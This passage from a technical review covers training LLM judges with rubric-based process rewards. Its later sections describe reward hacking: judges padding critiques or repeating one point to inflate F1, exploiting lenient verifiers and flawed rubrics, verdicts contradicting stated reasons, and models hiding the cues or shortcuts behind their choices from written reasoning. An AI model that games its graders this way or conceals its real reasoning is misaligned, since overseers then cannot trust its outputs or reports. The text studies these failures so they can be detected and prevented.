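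Points outside the rubric don't affect Keypoint-F1, whereas the core-argument F1 in RM-NLHF can fall when a critique makes a true argument that the human critique lacks. Keypoint-F1 is therefore fairer to thorough critiques, but it also doesn't penalize invented faults.

### The reward

The judge's reward combines its verdict with Keypoint-F1:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

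Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a correct verdict earns between 1 and 1.5. They gate the critique reward on a correct verdict because a judge rewarded for good critiques with wrong verdicts might learn to separate its critiques from its verdicts.

This reward is additive, so a shortcut can still score above the average in a group that contains wrong verdicts, as described in the previous section. However, EnGRICH subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus now matters.

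Suppose four judgements all have the correct verdict, one with a critique of quality 0.8 and three with shortcuts of quality 0.2. The rewards are 1.4, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1. Ordinary GRPO would turn these into advantages of +1.73 for the sound critique and −0.58 for each shortcut. EnGRICH gives +0.225 and −0.075. If one of the shortcuts had the wrong verdict, EnGRICH's advantages would be +0.5 for the sound critique, +0.2 for each remaining shortcut and −0.9 for the wrong verdict. The typical advantage would then be about four times as large as when all four verdicts are correct.

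The method therefore trains the judge mostly on verdicts and uses critiques as a weaker correction. This limits the damage from a bad rubric, but training also reduces shortcuts only slowly on the easy pairs where the additive bonus works best.

### Revising a failed critique

If all eight of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the pair provides no training signal. EnGRICH then picks one of the eight attempts at random and prompts the judge to revise it. The prompt includes the old critique, the rubric and the label for each point, but not the correct verdict or any indication that the old one was wrong.

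If the revised verdict is correct, the revision replaces the original. With a Keypoint-F1 of 0.8, it receives a reward of 1.4, which gives it an advantage of +1.225 and the other seven −0.175 each. The update treats the revision as if the judge had written it from the prompt and the two answers alone, so the judge learns to produce such a critique without the hints. Training never reinforces the judge's behaviour when it has the revision prompt, so the judge also doesn't learn to reverse its verdict whenever it is asked to revise. Reversal would always give the correct verdict, because revision happens only after eight wrong ones.

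The replacement depends only on the format and the verdict, so the new critique doesn't have to score better than the old one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't guarantee better evidence. A judge could keep its poor reasons, switch to the other answer and still earn a reward of at least 1, which would create a new case of false-positive reasoning. Pairs that the judge gets wrong all eight times are also likely to be mislabeled more often than average. On mislabeled pairs, guided revision would train the judge to argue for the worse answer.

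### Training the generator by ranking critiques

A generator trained only to imitate human critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs may write poor rubrics for other kinds of data. Li and colleagues therefore continue training the generator alongside the judge, while keeping the verifier fixed.

For each pair, the generator writes three or four rubrics. The verifier scores the judge's eight original critiques against each of them. A rubric earns a high reward if its scores put the critiques in the right order:

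$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \log \sigma(q_i - q_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of critique pairs in which critique $i$ should rank above critique $j$, $q_i$ and $q_j$ are their Keypoint-F1 scores under this rubric, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a rubric gives 0.75 to the critique that should rank higher and 0.25 to the other, that comparison contributes −0.47. Swapping the scores would contribute −0.97, and a tie would contribute −0.69.

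Critiques with correct verdicts rank above those with wrong ones. On pairs with human critiques, the reference rubric also ranks the critiques within each of these two groups, so the generator learns to distinguish a sound critique from one that reached the right verdict by luck. On the other pairs, only the verdict determines the ranking, so the generator learns nothing if all eight verdicts are correct or all are wrong.

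For four fifths of the data, then, the generator's reward depends only on verdicts. If critiques that praise the longer answer tend to end in the correct verdict, a rubric point about that answer's thoroughness will earn a high reward. Human reasons constrain the generator only during the initial imitation and on the remaining fifth of the data.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check each rubric point against the two answers, and counted a rubric as correct only if every point was correct. The share of correct rubrics rose with continued training. This is evidence that fewer rubrics contained invented points, but the points could still be trivial, since a rubric whose only point was a true remark about formatting would also pass.

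### Effects on the judges

Li and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, on 60,000 pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks. Of the training pairs, 12,000 had human critiques, all from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 had only labels and covered general requests, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, outcome only | Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B, outcome only | Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH |
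|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.16% | 77.06% | 75.78% | 77.71% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.28% | 65.42% | 55.61% | 59.85% |
| RM-Bench | 73.81% | 75.12% | 72.56% | 74.66% |
| SCAN-HPD (varied skills) | 74.60% | 77.48% | 75.24% | 78.27% |
| HREF (instruction following) | 56.22% | 62.60% | 64.27% | 66.91% |
| LitBench (stories) | 63.33% | 65.69% | 66.67% | 69.58% |
| WQ-Arena (writing quality) | 56.10% | 61.15% | 61.92% | 65.24% |
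| **Average** | **65.93%** | **69.22%** | **67.44%** | **70.32%** |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark with both models. The 4-billion-parameter judge was nearly as accurate as the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1, which was trained on different data and averaged 69.84%.

RC-GRPO did not beat outcome-only training in the same experiment, but it used only a fifth of the data, so the result is weak evidence against its reward.

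Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks and outcome-process inconsistency (OPI), which is lower for better critiques.

| Version | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B OPI | Gemma3-12B accuracy | Gemma3-12B OPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22% | 28.09% | 70.32% | 17.14% |
| No guided revision | 68.26% | 30.48% | 69.29% | 19.92% |
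| No process reward | 66.94% | 34.17% | 68.15% | 25.81% |
| Process reward and revision only on pairs with human critiques | 67.19% | 32.72% | 67.36% | 22.14% |
| Generator fixed after imitation | 66.24% | 33.85% | 66.68% | 23.02% |

Removing the process reward harmed the critiques most. With Gemma3-12B, inconsistency rose from 17.14% to 25.81% of correct verdicts. The version without the process reward still used guided revision, so these figures isolate the effect of scoring critiques and don't compare EnGRICH with outcome-only training. Scoring critiques also accounts for more than two points of accuracy with either model.

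The most surprising result is in the last row, where the generator had only imitated human critiques. Its rubrics barely reduced inconsistency with Qwen3-4B compared with no process reward, and the Gemma3-12B judge was less accurate than one trained on verdicts alone. Rubrics seem to help only if the generator adapts to the data and to the judge's critiques. Most of that adaptation depends on verdicts, so the fall in inconsistency with the adapted generator suggests that a verdict-based reward can improve rubrics when the generator starts from human reasons and continues to learn from some.

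That evidence comes from HelpSteer3, though, which also supplied the human critiques used in training. No one has compared the judges' reasons with human ones on the other 48,000 pairs, so the rubrics may have improved on HelpSteer3 but come to rely more on cues elsewhere. The accuracy gains on writing and instruction following don't settle this, because cues can raise accuracy too.

EnGRICH adds computation only during training, because the finished judge needs neither helper model. Each pair requires eight critiques, three or four rubrics and about 32 comparisons between the critiques and the rubrics. Li and colleagues report an overhead similar to that of RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO.

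### Paying for coverage first

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciGen-Verifier*, use rubrics for a judge of scientific drawings such as circuits and function plots. The judge reasons about the drawing, decides whether it is correct, explains its decision and, if there is a mistake, writes an instruction for fixing it. A separate model writes a checklist for each problem, with questions such as whether the curve passes through the origin. The rubric reward is the share of the checklist that the judge's reasoning addresses correctly:

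$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\text{number of points addressed correctly}}{\text{number of points on the checklist}}$$

Training has two stages. In the first, the total reward is $\alpha_t R_{\text{verdict}} + \beta_t R_{\text{rubric}}$, and the weights change with the judge's accuracy. While the judge is still often wrong, $\beta_t$ is relatively high, so the judge gets a large reward for examining the whole drawing. As accuracy rises, the weight shifts to the verdict. The second stage drops the checklist and rewards the verdict, together with an explanation and a correction that match the references.

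The first stage has no gating, so a judge can earn part of the reward for thorough reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict. If both weights were 0.5, covering the whole checklist but reaching the wrong verdict would earn the same reward as reaching the correct verdict without covering any of the points. EnGRICH rules out this partial reward, but Chen and colleagues accept it early in training because they found that their judge's failures came mostly from not looking at enough evidence.

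The table shows how each stage affected an 8-billion-parameter judge that had first been trained to imitate a stronger model. An explanation counts as correct only if the verdict is also correct, so the last column gives the share of correct verdicts with a wrong explanation.

| Training after imitation | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and explanation | Correct verdicts with a wrong explanation |
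|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.09% | 75.32% | 6.0% |
| Checklist stage only | 83.62% | 77.16% | 7.7% |
| Second stage only | 82.68% | 78.46% | 5.1% |
| Both stages | 86.28% | 81.79% | 5.2% |

The checklist stage improved verdicts more than it improved explanations, so the share of correct verdicts with a wrong explanation rose slightly. This may be because the checklist applies to the judge's reasoning, while the test covers the explanation written afterwards. Rewarding the explanation itself brought the share down again, and the two stages together gave the best results on both measures. Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model without this training, had almost the same verdict accuracy (86.03%), but only about 2% of its correct verdicts had a wrong explanation.

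### One rubric for every critique

Writing a new rubric for each item takes a lot of work and can introduce errors. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring all reasoning against the same general standards. Its judge is a guardrail that decides whether a user's request violates each policy in a list. GPT-OSS-120B rates the judge's reasoning from 1 to 5, and the rating changes the reward for the verdict. This is meant to separate verdicts that are "correct because the reasoning was sound" from those that are correct despite unsound reasoning.

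For a correct verdict, a rating of 3 leaves the reward unchanged, a rating of 5 multiplies it by up to 1.5, and a rating of 1 halves it. For a wrong verdict, poor reasoning increases the penalty by up to half, but good reasoning doesn't reduce it, so a persuasive argument for the wrong conclusion earns no credit, as under gating.

Adding the rating to a reward that already discouraged needless reasoning raised the judge's score for correct verdicts from 78.1 to 80.0 out of 100. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning behind correct verdicts was sound. A general rubric also can't specify the deciding point of a particular case, as item-specific rubrics are meant to, so the rating depends on whether GPT-OSS-120B can find that point.

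### Rubrics that guide the verdict

In the methods so far, a rubric scores the judge's reasoning after the judge has written it. Rubric-ARM, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, puts the rubric first. A generator reads the prompt and writes criteria, and the judge applies them to the two answers. The two models take turns learning:

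1. The generator stays fixed while the judge learns to reach correct verdicts with its rubrics.
2. The judge stays fixed while the generator learns to write rubrics that lead the judge to correct verdicts.

The generator's only reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge gets the same reward, plus a reward for following a format that requires it to explain how well the answers meet each criterion. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a similar scheme for judges that score one answer at a time, also trained on preference labels.

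Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prompt that opens with a definition of war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Two older judges lost track of the question. One reached no decision, and the other preferred an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the answer to address whether a thumb war is violence. This led its judge to the correct verdict and a sound critique, which rejected the off-topic answer for failing that criterion.

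Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% over ten test sets, against 70.1% for Rubric-RM, an earlier generator and judge that learned only by imitation. Without the format reward, Rubric-ARM's average fell to 72.6%. Making the judge work through every criterion therefore helps, even though nothing checks whether its comments are true. Unlike EnGRICH, Rubric-ARM needs both its generator and its judge for every judgment.

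### Learning which rubrics to trust

A judge that follows rubrics can follow bad ones too. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured the effect of good and bad rubrics on 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Each base model wrote several rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 picked out good and bad ones.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
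|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A bad rubric did about as much harm as a good one did good, and a typical one made little difference.

Their method, C2, trains a generator to write helpful rubrics and a judge to reject misleading ones. It defines both by their effect on the verdict. Let $l$ be the label, $\bar{l}$ the other answer, $x$ the prompt with both answers, and $r$ a rubric. The judge's margin is

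$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid x, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid x, r).$$

A positive margin means the judge favors the labelled answer. A rubric is helpful if the margin is positive and larger than without the rubric. It is misleading if the margin is negative and smaller than without the rubric.

Suppose the judge, with no rubric, gives the labelled answer a 60% chance of being better, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% gives a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% gives a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still favors the labelled answer.

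Kawabata and Sugawara sample 16 rubrics for each pair and keep the most helpful and the most misleading. They train the generator to prefer the helpful rubric to the misleading one. They also train the judge to label whether a rubric is helpful before it gives its verdict, with rewards for a correct label and a correct verdict. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

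On four benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B version averaged 78.5%, against 74.7% for a judge trained on verdicts without rubrics. With rubrics from a model four times its size, that judge did equally well. The Qwen3-8B version was also less affected by bad rubrics. When their share rose from 10% to 90%, its accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%. The weaker Tulu3 model sometimes rejected good rubrics, and when 90% of rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge.

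### Whether the error moves into the rubric

Rubric-ARM and C2 make judges more accurate, but neither paper measures how often a correct verdict is based on a sound critique. Their training may be unable to ensure sound critiques, because a poor criterion, like a poor critique, can lead to the correct verdict and then earn the same reward as a good one.

A criterion asking for thorough detail, for example, makes the judge pick the longer answer. If picking the longer answer is correct more often than a weak judge's attempts to check code, training on verdicts will favor this criterion over one asking for correct code. The judge would then apply the criterion faithfully and write a critique that follows from the rubric. Comparing the critique with the rubric would not reveal the mistake, which is in the choice of criterion.

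C2 is more exposed to this than Rubric-ARM. Its generator is given both answers, so it can choose criteria that suit one of them. If the answer labelled as better has headings and the other doesn't, a question about clear headings can count as helpful on that pair. Rubric-ARM's generator is given only the prompt, so it can't tailor a rubric to one answer, but it can still learn criteria that favor the usual winner.

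The most direct evidence comes from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) by Liu and Wang, who had both worked on Rubric-ARM. They first trained a new rubric generator, ReVeR, to imitate a stronger model that writes rubrics from the prompt without seeing any answers. They then trained it further with a reward of 1 if the scores from its rubrics put the preferred answer first and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose, but the rubrics agreed less well with those of experts. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in the judge they compared with STEP-GRM. During training on verdicts alone, that judge's criteria became less like human ones.

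C2 seems to show the opposite for its generator. GPT-5 rated its rubrics from 1 to 5, and the average for Qwen3-8B rose from 3.15 to 3.52 with training. However, GPT-5's instructions based the rating partly on how well a rubric distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, which is close to what the training rewarded. C2 also began with rubrics from an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which had plenty of room to improve, while ReVeR's generator had already learned from a much stronger model.

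A rubric trained on verdicts can reduce false-positive reasoning when it draws attention to something the judge would have overlooked, as with the thumb war. It won't reliably remove the error, because a convenient criterion can earn as much reward as a relevant one. EnGRICH has an advantage because some of its generator's training compares critiques by human standards, but it has the same problem on most of its data.

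One way to check a generator directly is to measure rubric recall, which *RubricBench* (2026) defines as the share of points in a human-written rubric that at least one generated point matches. Recall alone would miss convenient criteria that a generator adds to the human ones, so a full test should also count the generated points that no expert would accept as a reason. Applying the spurious correctness test to Rubric-ARM's and C2's critiques would then show whether better rubrics lead to better reasons or only to more correct verdicts.

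## How judges and policies can game process rewards

A process reward is meant to make sound critiques more common, but it reinforces whatever its scoring method accepts. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without producing the behavior its designers wanted. Some of the evidence here comes from judges, but much of it comes from policies and other solvers, and not all of that applies to judges.

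### Good reasons with a contradictory verdict

The simplest process reward scores only the judge's critique, not its verdict. Wang and colleagues tried this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rewarding the judge only for matching the human reviewers' reasons. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They mention this in a short note without figures, so it isn't clear how often it happened.

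This result is unsurprising because GRPO gives every token of a judgement, including the verdict, the same advantage. If a judgement makes all the reviewers' points and then picks the wrong answer, training makes both the good critique and the wrong verdict more likely. At first the verdict usually follows from the critique because the model already writes that way, but the reward does nothing to keep the two consistent. RC-GRPO solves this problem by multiplying the score for the reasons by the outcome reward.

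### Paying for critiques that end in the wrong verdict

A milder version keeps the outcome reward but also rewards good critiques that end in wrong verdicts. Gating prevents this, and two papers measured what happens without it. The first trained judges, and the second, *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained solvers to answer questions about very long collections of documents.

| Model | Gated process reward | Ungated process reward | Outcome reward only |
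|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF judge, 7B, average of seven benchmarks | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.6% |
| LongTraceRL solver, 4B, average of five benchmarks | 59.0 | 57.1 | 53.7 |

Removing the gate lowered the RM-NLHF judge's average by about 0.6 points, from a corrected 0.6344 to 0.6282. The RM-NLHF paper reports a 2.0-point drop because it gives the gated judge's average as 0.6481. The ungated judge did worse on five benchmarks and slightly better on two. Wang and colleagues also tracked how closely the judge's critiques resembled human ones. Without gating, the resemblance stopped improving later in training and sometimes declined, although the judge was now earning rewards for more of its critiques.

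Each LongTraceRL question requires the solver to follow a chain of linked Wikipedia entries, and the process reward is the share of those entries mentioned in the response. Lin and colleagues feared that the solver would learn to list names from the documents, so they gated this reward to exclude wrong answers. Without the gate, the combined reward was higher even though both of its parts were lower. They take this as a sign of a misleading objective, but the ungated total is higher partly because it includes points for wrong answers. The benchmark results are better evidence, since removing the gate lowered scores by about five points on two benchmarks, although it raised them by 1.4 points on another.

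Gating matters most when every attempt fails. Suppose a judge gets a pair wrong four times, and one of its critiques resembles the human one. With gating, all four rewards are 0 and the pair provides no training signal. Without gating, the judgement containing that critique gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct verdict would get, so training reinforces the wrong verdict along with the critique.

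Gating penalizes a sound critique when the label is wrong. Suppose the label marks the worse answer as better. Three judgements accurately explain why the other answer is better, and a fourth follows a shortcut to the labelled answer. With an additive reward like RM-NLHF's, the sound judgements earn 0 and the shortcut earns about 1.1, so training reinforces the shortcut.

Removing the gate wouldn't help in this case. If each sound critique earned 0.4, the rewards would be 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.1, which give the same GRPO advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1.1. Removing the gate would only separate critiques that disagree with the label from one another, and comparison with a human critique would give those critiques little credit anyway. The gate does more harm in methods such as EnGRICH, whose rubrics are generated without the label and could credit a sound critique on a mislabelled pair. Better labels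 would help all of these methods more than removing the gate.

### Long lists and repeated points

RM-NLHF's first process reward used recall, which never falls when a critique gets longer. The judge learned to write too many points, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

Wang and colleagues then switched to F1, which also counts precision. This worked at first, but after longer training the critiques became very long, the process reward rose implausibly high, and the outcome reward fell. The judge had learned to keep repeating the same point, both with F1 and with the meta-judge that predicts the reward.

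Repetition can inflate F1 if the model that compares critiques counts every copy. Suppose a human makes two core points, and the judge makes one of them plus three others. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the judge states the matching point seven times, precision rises to 7/10 and F1 to 0.58, so the critique qualifies. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. They don't report how well this worked.

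RC-GRPO blocks repetition more directly, because each human reason can match only one of the judge's reasons. But its score never falls when the judge adds reasons at the end of its list. If a human gives four reasons and the judge's first two match, the score is 0.5. If the judge then adds ten guesses, the score stays at 0.5 if none match and rises to 0.56 if only the tenth does. Wang and colleagues limit the length of the list when they test judges with rationale consistency, but not when they train them. Using the same limit in training would close this loophole.

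When the reward is gated, a limit on total length also discourages padding, but only in extreme cases. Around step 120 of LongTraceRL's training, many responses grew so long that they reached the limit before giving an answer. They earned nothing, and the solver went back to shorter responses. A judge would likewise lose its reward if it padded its critique until it had no room for a verdict.

### Rubrics that say what to include but not what to avoid

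Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studied how this affects policies that answer medical and science questions. Its rubrics put 90.2% of the weight on things to include, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

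Three frontier models then compared the trained medical policy with the untrained one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics for comparison.

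*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to weighted sums of rubric points, in which several easy points can make up for missing the one that matters. The paper tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Its alternative, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria are met. It also cancels that credit if the answer has a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care.

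| Edit to the answer | Summed criteria | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so deleting the key advice had no clear effect under the first two schemes. Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping, but only ProRubric penalized the omission, and the penalty was small.

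The paper also measured appropriateness with physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Summed criteria lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 54.1 before training to 26.0. ProRubric lowered it less, to 36.8.

These results all concern policies, but rubrics for critiques have similar weaknesses. EnGRICH's rubric lists only points the critique should make, so a critique loses no reward for inventing a fault outside the rubric. The rubric also weights its points equally, so a critique that makes four minor points but misses the deciding one has a Keypoint-F1 of 0.89 and earns 1.44 out of a possible 1.5. R-Align's meta-judge is less vulnerable to this omission because it requires the deciding factors.

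Some evidence suggests that EnGRICH's judges didn't simply pad their critiques. Adding the process reward lowered outcome-process inconsistency, which padding with extra core arguments would tend to raise. Counting the false claims in critiques before and after training would be a more direct test. A practical fix would be to mark the deciding point as required and subtract reward for each invented fault, though the penalty needs a model that checks claims against the answers.

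### Checkers and rubrics that make mistakes

Even a good rubric fails if the model applying it too readily marks criteria as satisfied. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that, according to the model scoring a policy in training, the policy had newly learned to satisfy. They measured the share of these that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%.

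The scorer made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. A verifier that checks critiques could make all three. If a rubric point is that answer B's multiplication is wrong, a lenient verifier might accept "B's calculation could be clearer". EnGRICH's verifier is a small model that stays fixed during training, so the judge has plenty of time to learn what the verifier wrongly accepts.

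Generated rubrics can also reward false claims. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials and gives no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that said the evidence didn't allow an estimate scored 36.

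Such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. On 45 especially difficult tasks, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a careful record of what the evidence supported. When three of the models were told to reward faithful use of evidence, 22% to 49% of their rubrics for these difficult tasks could still be exploited. The exact rates are uncertain, because when Qin and colleagues changed only the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest, the success rate for one set of attacks rose from 33% to 76%.

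The study covers answers rather than critiques, and it includes no training. The attacking model also read each rubric before writing its answer. A judge in training never sees the rubric, so it can exploit only mistakes that recur across many rubrics. Rubric writers do make such mistakes. If a rubric generator often treats missing evidence as proof that a claim is false, a judge could earn more reward by learning to make the same mistake in its critiques.

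### Meta-judges that score everything alike

A meta-judge that gives every critique the same score provides no training signal. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove this for a constant $c$ that is added to every reward in a group:

$$\frac{(r_i + c) - \text{mean}(r + c)}{\text{std}(r + c)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A constant bonus raises each reward and the mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. With gating, only correct verdicts get the bonus, which multiplies their rewards by a constant. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that too, as it did for the bonus that Raychev and colleagues tried. EnGRICH doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so giving every correct verdict the same bonus would make its updates larger, but it still wouldn't favor one correct critique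 over another.

Han and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a planner, a model that writes reasoning for a second, frozen model to turn into a program. When they asked an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model to score the reasoning against a rubric, it gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 samples. With this model as the scorer, the system solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% with no reward for reasoning and 54.9% with a specially trained scorer.

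Nearly constant scores may do more harm than constant ones. Suppose all eight verdicts on a pair are correct, and the meta-judge gives seven critiques a 1.0 and one a 0.9 for no good reason. GRPO turns that small difference into an advantage of −2.65 for the lower-scored critique and +0.38 for each of the others, so random errors would matter as much as real differences. If a meta-judge gave perfect scores as often as the one in this experiment, independently each time, about 31% of groups of eight would contain at least one lower score.

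Han and colleagues got more useful scores by training the scoring model on groups of solutions to the same problem. Each group had one good solution and several copies of it with planted errors. On new mathematics problems of the same kind, the trained model ranked the good solution above a flawed one 99% of the time. The same method could train meta-judges for critiques, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones judges really make. Developers can check for this problem before training by measuring how much a meta-judge's scores vary within a group.

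### Reasons written after the decision

The objections so far concern bad critiques that earn a high reward. Unfaithful critiques are a deeper problem, because a critique can deserve its reward and still have nothing to do with how the judge reached its verdict. The judge might choose an answer because it is longer, then write the reasons that the meta-judge rewards. A better reference or a stricter rubric wouldn't catch this.

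*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often don't mention what influenced their choices. The researchers added irrelevant labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels. The table shows how much more often a judge chose the first answer when it had the newer date, and how often the judge's reasons mentioned the dates. ELI5 contains factual explanations and LitBench contains stories.

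| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: dates mentioned | LitBench: shift | LitBench: dates mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71% on LitBench, and it never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them when judging factual answers but almost never when judging stories, so whether a model mentions a cue can depend on the task.

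These were older models that had not been specially trained as judges, and Marioriyad and colleagues used only 100 pairs from each dataset. The instructions to the judges also listed the verdict before the reason. If the judges answered in that order, their reasons could not have influenced the verdict. Generative reward models write the critique first, so the critique can affect the verdict, though it may not.

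A process reward could make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

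Strict process rewards put similar pressure on a judge. Suppose a judge prefers an answer because of its bullet points. If the judge's critique cites them, R-Align gives it no reward. If the judge makes the same choice but cites the answer's empathy, as the reference critique does, it gets the full reward. Training could therefore teach the judge to stop relying on bullet points or merely to stop mentioning them.

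The comparison with Google's accident is limited because the penalty only discouraged the model from writing certain things, whereas a process reward also gives the judge credit for finding the deciding point. A judge generally has to do the multiplication to say that B's product should be 2,508, and once the result is in the critique, it can influence the verdict. Vague but plausible reasons, such as greater empathy, are easier to add after choosing a verdict.

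The results so far fit both explanations. On HelpSteer3, R-Align left the 14B judge with much less spurious correctness than outcome-only training did, but barely changed its accuracy. The judge may have made the same decisions and explained them better, or it may have reasoned better while doubtful labels limited its accuracy. RC-GRPO's larger accuracy gains suggest that its judges' decisions did change, but Li and colleagues did not reproduce those gains.

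Some judges also reason privately before they write a critique. RM-NLHF compares only the critique with a human critique, so it doesn't score the private reasoning directly. This is safer than scoring everything, but not completely safe, because GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, including those in the private reasoning.

### Testing whether the reasons matter

One test is to change the evidence that a critique cites and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the judge prefers A in the pair where B gives the wrong product, and cites that error. If A is also longer, the judge may have relied on length instead, in which case shortening A should affect the verdict more than correcting B's product.

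| Edit | If the verdict depends on the error | If the verdict depends on length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct B's product | The preference for A weakens or reverses | Little change |
| Make B longer without adding content | Little change | The preference moves towards B |
| Reword a sentence the critique doesn't cite | Little change | Little change |

Measuring the probability of each verdict is better than counting reversals, because a judge may have several good reasons for preferring A. If B also ignores part of the question, correcting the product should weaken the preference for A without reversing it.

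This test shows whether the judge is sensitive to the error, but not whether the written critique affects the verdict. The judge could detect the error and choose A before writing about it. A second test therefore keeps the answers the same but replaces the critique's sentence about the error with a true but trivial remark, then lets the judge continue to its verdict. If the probabilities don't change across many such pairs, the critique probably isn't affecting the verdicts. Replacing the sentence with a false one would be less informative, since a good judge might detect the mistake and ignore it.

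A third test compares verdicts with and without critiques. Han and colleagues used this idea in their reward by multiplying the quality score for a piece of reasoning by how much that reasoning raised the frozen model's chance of success. When they added the quality score without this check, the system scored 51.6%, slightly worse than the 52.3% it scored with no reward for reasoning. Reasoning that the scoring model rated highly was therefore not always useful.

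For a judge, the corresponding measure is

$$u = P(\hat{l} = l \mid x, y_a, y_b, c) - P(\hat{l} = l \mid x, y_a, y_b),$$

the increase in the chance of a correct verdict when it follows critique $c$. A separate, frozen model should give both verdicts if developers want to use $u$ as a reward. Otherwise the judge could raise $u$ by getting worse at judging without a critique. Single estimates are also noisy. With three samples of each kind, as in Han and colleagues' main experiments, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.41. That is a problem for rewarding individual critiques, but it averages out in a test on thousands of pairs. Even then, a high $u$ would show that the critiques are useful to the frozen model, not that the judge relied on them.

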